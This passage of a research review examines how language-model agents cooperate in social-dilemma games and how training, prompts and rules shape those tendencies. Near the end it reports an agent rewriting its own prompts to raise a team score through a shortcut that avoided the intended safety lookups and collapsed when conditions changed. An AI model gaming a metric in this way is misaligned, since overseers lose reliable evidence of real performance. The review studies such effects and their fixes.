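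Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning itself caused free-riding. The high setting had only one run, so the trend is tentative.

Llama agents contributed as much as people on average, but they enforced cooperation almost entirely through rewards, while people punished 1.66 times for every reward. In Affonso's study, the same model cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after a partner had cooperated and 22 per cent after a partner had defected. A high contribution in one game is therefore weak evidence that a model is generally cooperative.

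### What newer models do

These reasoning models are all old now, and newer results do not show that reasoning generally reduces cooperation. Kumar and colleagues compared thinking and ordinary variants among their 41 open models, using a scale from 0 (the social optimum) to 1 (the Nash equilibrium). Thinking variants were 0.02 closer to the Nash equilibrium on average (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.11). This is consistent with a modest effect in either direction, but not with one as large as the difference between GPT-4o and o1. Asking models to reason step by step changed their scores by only 0.003.

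Switching reasoning on or off in the same model also makes little difference to cooperation. In Affonso's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had cooperation rates of 39.3 and 39.8 per cent in its two modes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 28.5 per cent without extended thinking and 26.5 per cent with it.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o. In one-shot social dilemmas, all the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned. When games lasted an uncertain number of rounds, Gemini 3 Flash achieved 63 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation when it reasoned and 65 per cent when it didn't.

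The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points, so the one-shot defections do not show what these models would do by default. GPT-4o received the same instruction and still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where it recognised that one action was always more profitable but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Some of the apparent generosity of older models may therefore come from failing to follow a selfish instruction.

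Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train even ordinary models on text written by reasoning models. If so, turning off the reasoning mode would not remove habits the model learned from that text. This would explain why models from different generations differ much more than the two modes of one model.

Newer reasoning models can also cooperate often when they have a reason to. In the 20-round prisoner's dilemma by de Melo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 cooperated 54 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 43 per cent, while Claude 4.6 and Claude 3.5 both cooperated about 57 per cent of the time. The newer models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an extortionate one. Reasoning models can still differ greatly from one another in how they treat a partner that can no longer retaliate. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated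 and GPT-5.2 always defected.

The comparison between generations does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. De Melo and colleagues also asked the newer models to explain every choice, but did not ask the older models to do so in the main experiment.

### Rewarding agents for their own score

Reinforcement learning can make models behave selfishly if it rewards each agent only for its own score. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models this way in three two-player dilemmas. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma that the prompt did not name, with actions called A and B. The models started out cooperative, but by the end of training their average earnings had fallen to the level of greedy play.

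The standard method treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. It takes no account of the fact that the partner is learning too and will respond to greed with greed. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the agent's average result. Standard training strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, $A^1$. Advantage Alignment uses

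$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

where $A^2$ is the partner's advantage, β sets how much the partner counts and γ gives less weight to older rounds.

Suppose an action leaves the agent 1 point below its average and its partner 3 points above. If the agent has done well recently, the weighted sum of its past advantages might be 2. With βγ equal to 1, the total is then −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training makes the action more likely. If the agent has done badly and the sum is −2, the total is −7, and training makes the action less likely. The agent thus learns to help a partner when their past interactions have gone well for it, and to stop when they haven't.

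Agents trained this way cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. An agent that was still learning could not exploit them, but greedy agents exploited GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training. The trained agents' conditional cooperation resembles reciprocity, but they learned it in repeated games where it increased their rewards, so it may be calculated.

Better group results don't necessarily show that a model has gained a new motive, either. In *ToMPO*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to choose partners and invest effort in groups, partly by copying decisions made by o3. Their method did 35 per cent better than a standard one on measures that included the group's payoff and whether the model followed the rules. Some of that gain could come from the model giving fewer invalid answers.

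### Teaching GPT-4o a preference

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to train a specific preference into GPT-4o. They used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player sees the other's move before choosing. Before training, GPT-4o cooperated 98 per cent of the time when the other player had cooperated, compared with 31 per cent for people, and its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. It remained highly cooperative when prompts described it as purely self-interested or as partly moral.

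They then fine-tuned two copies of the model, one to be self-interested and one to be moral, on 400 worked examples each. The correct answer in every example was the choice that gave the highest value of

$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat{y}) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

where $\pi(x,\hat{y})$ is what the agent expects to earn from strategy *x* given its beliefs $\hat{y}$ about others, and $\pi(x,x)$ is what it would earn if everyone used the same strategy. The moral weight κ was 0 for the self-interested agent and 0.5 for the moral one. The examples gave both agents the average beliefs of people in an earlier experiment, who expected 28 per cent of others to return cooperation and 11 per cent to cooperate after a defection.

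In one example, both players earn 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 90 and the other earns 34. A self-interested player who moves second always defects. But a self-interested player who moves first should cooperate, because the second player has a 28% chance of cooperating in response to cooperation and an 11% chance in response to defection. The first player's expected score is therefore 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 ≈ 47 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 ≈ 44 from defecting.

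A moral player who moves second should return cooperation. Given its beliefs, doing so lowers its average payoff across the two roles by about 1.5 points. But it would earn 81 points in either role if everyone returned cooperation, compared with an average of 62 if nobody did (34 when moving first and 90 when moving second).

Lu and colleagues estimated κ and the Fehr–Schmidt weights α and β before and after training, using choices in this game as well as a trust game and an ultimatum game.

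| Lu and colleagues | α (being behind) | β (being ahead) | κ (moral weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested agent | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Its target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral agent | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Its target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The moral agent came close to its target for κ, the moral weight, but kept much of GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead. The self-interested agent lost most of that aversion, but its κ rose when it should have stayed near zero. Lu and colleagues treat these estimates as summaries of behaviour, not as measurements of what happens inside the model.

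The change was large in the game used for training. The self-interested agent never returned cooperation, while the moral agent returned it 89 per cent of the time. But the self-interested agent also cooperated every time it moved first, even when its stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn more. In one version, each player earned 45 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 90 and the other player 10. The agent's stated beliefs were that others would return cooperation 50 per cent of the time and cooperate after a defection 47 per cent of the time. By those beliefs, cooperating would earn it 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50.

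Lu and colleagues think this happened because they included many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice. The agent seems to have learned the usual answer for a player who moves first instead of working out which answer had the higher payoff.

### Does the preference carry over?

The other two games test whether the agents learned a general preference. In the trust game, a self-interested receiver should keep everything, but this agent returned money 55 per cent of the time. It did so more often when keeping everything would leave it with 90 points and the sender with 10 than when the amounts were 80 and 20. A player who dislikes being ahead would behave this way, so some of GPT-4o's original tendency may have survived training.

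In the ultimatum game, a responder who refused an unequal offer received 10 points, so a self-interested responder should have accepted every offer.

| Offers accepted, per cent (Lu and colleagues) | 40 points | 30 points | 25 points | 20 points | 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 96 | 90 | 88 | 81 |
| GPT-4o before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 54 |
| Self-interested agent | 100 | 96 | 24 | 14 | 0 |
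| Moral agent | 67 | 66 | 60 | 26 | 2 |

Training GPT-4o to maximise its earnings in one game made it refuse more of the profitable offers in another. The moral agent also refused some offers, although Lu and colleagues say that a player with this kind of morality would accept any offer. In the training answers, the self-interested player always defected when it moved second, so the self-interested model may have carried over a habit of choosing the uncooperative option. That would not explain why it still accepted the higher offers.

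The two agents behaved differently outside these games. When asked about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, the self-interested agent was less willing to buy one if its family might be inside, while the moral agent's answer did not depend on who was inside. In a simulated market with two sellers, every agent set higher prices when the prompt encouraged high prices than when it encouraged competition. The difference was largest for the original GPT-4o and smallest for the moral agent, so training made the agents' pricing less sensitive to the prompt.

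*MoralReason* (2025) criticises this line of research for relying on specific games. In an earlier study by Tennant and colleagues, a trained model did carry a moral framework over to other games, but *MoralReason* argues that this does not prove much because the training and test games were so similar.

Ways of reasoning may carry over more easily than preferences. In *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), researchers trained a model on economics problems and then tested it on unfamiliar interactive games. It won more often, and in one example it listed the possible sequences of moves and reasoned backwards from the end without being told to. An agent that learns this method could become less cooperative in a repeated game with a known final round, even if its training never mentioned selfishness.

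Training can also change what a model expects of others. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models on documents about people who use AI, closely matched except for the users' main motive, such as helping others or exploiting them. Models trained on documents about exploitative users expected strangers to return less in trust games, and sent less to people. They also attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models. Sending less is a reasonable response to expecting less in return, so it does not imply that the models cared less about their partners. But the same training also lowered their scores on general tests of alignment, so it changed more than their expectations of others.

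### How long a trained disposition lasts

Unlike a prompted disposition, a trained one remains when the prompt changes. Lu and colleagues' agents behaved much the same with or without a description of who they were. But a trained disposition can still be inconsistent, as the self-interested agent's refusals show. It is also harder to inspect than a sentence in a prompt, and it can disappear when the developer retrains the model.

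Whether a social value learned in training survives depends on what later training rewards. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on texts that gave it a concern for animals. Further training to be helpful weakened this concern significantly, while further training in programming preserved it. Helpfulness training may compete more directly with a social value because both affect how the model responds to people's requests. The result comes from one small model and one set of texts, and nobody has shown that it applies to fairness or reciprocity.

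*Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that a model forgets less of its earlier behaviour when it learns a new task from its own attempts than from examples written by someone else. This suggests that fine-tuning a cooperative model on transcripts of a company's best negotiators would risk losing more of its cooperation than letting it practise negotiating and rewarding its successes.

An average can hide the early stages of such a loss. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses an idealised learner that has formed a disposition to obey a rule from *n* observations. Reversing the disposition takes about *n* contrary observations, but there is an even chance that the learner will have broken the rule at least once after only about

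$$\sqrt{2n \ln 2}$$

of them. The reason is that a small chance of breaking the rule, growing with each contrary observation, soon adds up over many decisions. If the learner started with 10,000 observations, it would take about 10,000 more to reverse the disposition but only about 118 to make a first violation as likely as not. The paper proposes testing this on an open language model by giving it social training and then training that rewards only finishing the task, and repeating the experiment in the opposite order.

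## Whether a designer can rely on these tendencies

A company might build a team of agents from a model because it shares generously in games. This makes sense only if the model also shares in the company's own work, and keeps doing so when the prompt, the stakes or the model version changes. The company must also want that much sharing.

An agent's resemblance to people is a poor guide to whether a designer can rely on it, because an agent that behaved just like people would also free-ride and loaf. The agents that kept giving in Teo's public goods game while people's contributions fell imitated people poorly, but they would contribute more to a common fund.

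### From six games to a science report

Kumar and colleagues tested whether play in games predicts teamwork. They profiled each of their 41 open models by its average choices in six games. These included the weakest-link game, the common pool and a version of the pool in which players can pay to sanction members of their own group. They also included a collective-risk game, in which everyone may lose their savings unless the players together contribute 100 tokens, and a public goods game with one pot for the player's group and another for everyone.

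The sixth was the multiplicative production game, in which players withdraw units from a shared pool of 200 to raise the quality of their work. If *q* is the number of units a player withdraws divided by ten, each group of five produces

$$P = 1000 \times \frac{\text{units left in the pool}}{200} \times q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5$$

and both groups must reach 50 to earn the reward. If everyone withdraws 6, each group produces about 54. A player who then drops to 5 cuts their group's production to about 46, which saves that player 1 unit and loses the reward of 20. Free-riding doesn't pay from that position, so a low withdrawal is more likely to reflect doubt about the others than greed. Withdrawing more than 6 is wasteful if everyone else withdraws 6.

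The same models then worked as teams on four kinds of data analysis, such as detecting faults in industrial sensors. Each project had four teams of two or three agents, which prepared the data, built a model, evaluated it and wrote a report. They shared a budget of $0.50 to $10 for the text they processed. Kumar and colleagues ran 17,388 simulations under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports for accuracy (whether they found the true patterns), quality (how rigorous they were) and completeness (whether they had every section).

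The statistical analysis treats a model's average in each game as a noisy measurement of its underlying tendency. It then predicts the report scores from a weighted sum of the six tendencies, three ability benchmarks, the model's size and type, and the conditions of the run. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each weight in the table is the predicted change in a score when a tendency is one standard deviation higher and everything else is equal.

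| Weight (Kumar and colleagues) | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Multiplicative production: units withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: amount taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (uncertain) |
| Common pool with sanctions: amount taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
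| Public goods: given to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models which coordinate well and invest in team production write better reports. The weights only partly support the claim about coordination. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but these were also less complete and of lower quality. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game, the usual sign of cooperation, wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

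Only the production game has weights with the same sign for all three scores, and that sign does not fit well with the second half of the claim. The prompt describes withdrawals as productive effort that the player pays for, so models that invested more in production wrote worse reports. Kumar and colleagues interpret a high withdrawal as taking too much from a shared resource. That interpretation is reasonable for a model that withdraws 9 units but not for one that moves from 3 to 5, and a single weight treats both cases alike.

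The two common-pool weights for quality are too large to interpret separately. The weight for the ordinary pool implies that a model two standard deviations greedier in that game would score 1.3 points higher on a scale only 1 point long. The weight for the pool with sanctions cancels most of this effect, so a model one standard deviation greedier in both games would gain only 0.13. Large opposite weights are common when two predictors measure nearly the same thing.

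### How good is the prediction?

Each model has only one profile, so the 3,473 combinations contain at most 41 independent profiles, and fewer if models from the same family are similar. The analysis uses these profiles to estimate weights for six games and five other model characteristics. Ability could also explain some of the association, because a capable model may both understand the games and write good reports. The benchmarks cover instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics, but not skill with the software tools that the teams used.

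There is a further problem in the published equation, which has no separate term for each model. Suppose one model writes good reports for a reason that the equation leaves out, such as skill with tools. All of its reports, from about 85 combinations on average, will then score higher than predicted, and the analysis will count them as 85 independent pieces of evidence. If the unexplained parts of two scores from the same model have a correlation of only 0.1, the combinations carry about as much information on differences between models as

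$$\frac{3473}{1 + 84 \times 0.1} \approx 369$$

independent ones, and the intervals should be about three times as wide. The interval for weakest-link effort and accuracy, published as 0.008 to 0.030, would then include zero. The weights for the production game would remain distinguishable from zero.

Kumar and colleagues included a term for each model when they analysed play in the games, but the appendix lists no such terms for the reports. Their robustness check addresses a different risk, that the report scores influenced the estimates of the tendencies, by estimating the tendencies from the games alone with the other controls unchanged. Most of the weights kept their sign and remained clear, although the common-pool weight for quality fell from 0.651 to 0.418.

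A stronger test would leave out one family of models, fit the weights on the rest, and predict how well that family's teams perform. Kumar and colleagues report no such test, so "predict" here means an association within the models they studied.

### A motive or a screening score?

Even a reliable association would not show that a social motive carried over from the games to the team tasks. The agents on a project all worked towards the same report, and none of them gained by spending more of the budget than the others. They also rarely ran short of money. At the prices charged in the experiment, the median token counts cost about $0.15 per run, and only two of the 41 models spent more than $0.50 on average. A larger budget made no detectable difference to any of the scores.

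The games may partly measure whether a model adapts to the rules. Some small models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose numbers close to the maximum in several games. They chose almost full effort in the weakest-link game, which looks cooperative, and took almost everything from the common pool, which looks greedy. In the collective-risk game they gave about 9 tokens per round, when 1 from each player would have been enough. A habit of choosing large numbers would explain all of these results. It would also lead to high withdrawals in the production game, so the link between high withdrawals and poor reports may come from models that adapt little to the rules.

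Theory-of-mind prompts, which ask agents to reason about what others think, offer a more direct test because the experimenters could vary them within the same model. In the games, these prompts moved play closer to the social optimum by 0.035, on a scale where 1 is the distance from the optimum to the Nash equilibrium. In the science projects, they raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy, quality, or how often teams passed work to each other. The shift in the games was small, so a large improvement in the reports was unlikely, but these results do not suggest that making a model play more cooperatively also makes its reports more accurate.

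The profile could be useful for screening models even if it has nothing to do with motives. One round of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science project. But Kumar and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations for a reliable profile, which takes about as long as three science projects. A designer with one job in mind would probably learn more by running that job three times. The games make more sense for comparing many models for many jobs, provided the weights hold for models outside the study.

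A screening score also has to stay similar when the conditions change. Han and colleagues found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed cooperation, and they recommend that researchers routinely report how sensitive their results are to scale. A designer could similarly check how the score changes with the units, language and order of options that the real job will use. The designer would need to repeat the test with every new model version, since cooperation can change greatly between versions from the same company. Affonso argues that the ability benchmarks companies use to choose agents will miss such changes, but also cautions that nobody has yet shown that the tendencies measured in those games carry over to negotiations with real money at stake.

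### What people want from an agent that bargains for them

A stable and predictable tendency can still be the wrong one. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people to rate how socially appropriate a language model's choices on someone's behalf were. Participants earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly selected question matched the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of rather than their own opinions. Answers were coded from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

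In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated eleven ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Some read that a person had made the division, and others read that the person had delegated it to a language model. Both groups rated an even split as most appropriate, but the model's choice received lower ratings than a person's identical choice whenever the recipient got £7 or less. The gap was largest when the recipient got £4 (0.21) or £5 (0.20).

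Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise that people dislike ungenerous offers from a machine. An even split is not ungenerous, so the drop for that offer suggests that some participants also disliked the delegation itself. A designer could not remove that objection by making the agent fairer.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US judged how appropriate it is to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. They considered it more appropriate to refuse an offer of 6 or more out of 10 when it came from a model than when it came from a person, probably because the model was giving away too much of its user's money. For low offers, they made no clear distinction between the two. They also saw no clear difference between a model refusing an offer for its user and a person refusing it directly, so they seem to accept machines as enforcers of fairness.

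These answers suggest that an agent should be neither stingy nor lavish with its user's money. Several models in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum experiment would do badly by that standard, since GPT-5 mini offered very little and Llama 3.2 3B offered well over half. But the participants judged as onlookers, and a person whose own money is at stake may want a tougher negotiator than onlookers approve of. A designer would have to decide whose view to follow.

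### Trusting the default or supplying a motive

The simplest design policy is to choose a cooperative model and leave it alone. This assumes that the developer has given the model a tendency that suits the job and will preserve it in later versions. It also assumes that nobody will replace the model with one that earns more for its own user.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population of six models playing social dilemmas. The models started in equal numbers, and those that earned more points became more common, replacing the others. GPT-4o was the only one that often cooperated in one-shot games, and it earned the least, so it disappeared from the population. The remaining models then earned less because they could no longer exploit its cooperation.

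A designer gets more control by adding a motive through a prompt or training, but must be able to do this for every agent that matters. Tewolde and colleagues object that this approach relies on other users and developers choosing to make their agents considerate. Their objection is strong for agents that trade with other companies' agents, but much weaker for a team run by one company.

An agent with a social motive still has to turn it into suitable actions. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, most models fell short of perfect play even with explicit instructions for sharing information. The paper attributes the shortfall to the lack of any private reward for helping. However, sharing cost the agents nothing, so mistakes in following the procedure could also explain it. In another version, agents earned $1,000 for each piece of information they shared, a tenth of the value of a task,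 and some models became more responsive. Such a bonus is just text in the prompt, so it works only if the agent acts as though the money matters.

### Making the outcome depend less on motive

A designer can also change the rules so that even a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with agents told to maximise their own points. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other player gets nothing. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector gives the other player 2 points, cooperating always earns 2 points and defecting always earns 1.

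They also tested a mediator, a program to which players can delegate their decision. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. In the repeated games, players either kept the same partner or met new ones and saw a record of each new partner's past behaviour.

| Share of the possible gain from cooperation, per cent (Tewolde and colleagues) | Six models in equal numbers | After higher-earning models spread |
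|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-shot game | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| New partners, with their own record | 32 | – |
| New partners, with a record that also covers their past partners | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

Competition between models eliminated the little cooperation there was in the ordinary game but increased cooperation under the new rules, because those rules made cooperating profitable. The agents wrote the contracts themselves and voted on them, and one good proposal was usually enough for the whole group. Reputation worked worst, even though in game theory it can also support full cooperation. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

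These rules work only if someone enforces the payments and the agents respond to points. In Malenfant's tests with scripted partners, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Nemotron-3 Ultra closely followed their own payoffs, while Fable 5 nearly always helped, even when doing so lost it points. But in the ordinary two-agent game, where nothing guaranteed that helping would succeed, Fable 5's rate of helping fell from 56 to 6 per cent when a lookup deducted 0.15 points instead of none. A designer who had seen only one of these results would badly misjudge how Fable 5 responds to incentives.

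Rewarding the team's result can also undermine the behaviour a designer wants. Malenfant had Muse Spark 1.1 revise its own prompts to raise the score in the same game, where agents pay to look up which option is unsafe for a teammate. Team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but lookups fell from 51 per cent to almost none. The revised prompts included an instruction to avoid the option with the highest visible value, which was always the unsafe one in those games. When Malenfant made the danger unrelated to visible value, success with the revised prompts fell to 12.5 per cent, compared with 89 per cent with the original prompts.

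Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, rewards a lookup only if it improves the result. It replays each case with and without the lookup, and with the danger in different places, so no simple rule about visible values can solve every case. With the resulting prompts, Muse Spark's teams succeeded every time, even after the danger moved. But when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, only 7 per cent of lookups improved the result, so the agents usually looked up information they didn't need.

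How a training program divides credit matters for the same reason. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which agents search documents for contradictions. Two members report the same correct finding, and a third makes only wrong claims. Rewarding each member for its own success gives the first two full credit each for the same finding, while a team reward gives the third member as much as the others. Credit based on the Shapley value splits the reward for the finding between the first two and penalizes the third for its errors.

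Training agents with individual credit may help even when they need to agree. In *COSAC* (2026), four copies of a very small Qwen model took turns answering science questions, and each saw the earlier answers. Giving each agent separate credit during training helped most clearly when the reward depended on a correct consensus. The experiment used only ten questions, so it is weak evidence about large teams doing varied work.

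A designer can enforce some rules in software instead of relying on rewards. A program can refuse any withdrawal above a limit, or block an order until the agent has opened its messages, whatever the agent would prefer. Other arrangements depend on someone doing a job properly, as with the safety lead in the sepsis experiment. A designer can test how much a team depends on its members' motives by replacing one member with an agent told to care only about its own score, as Piatti and colleagues did with the newcomer to their fishing village. If the lake still has fish after a year, that is mainly because of the rules, not the members' motives.
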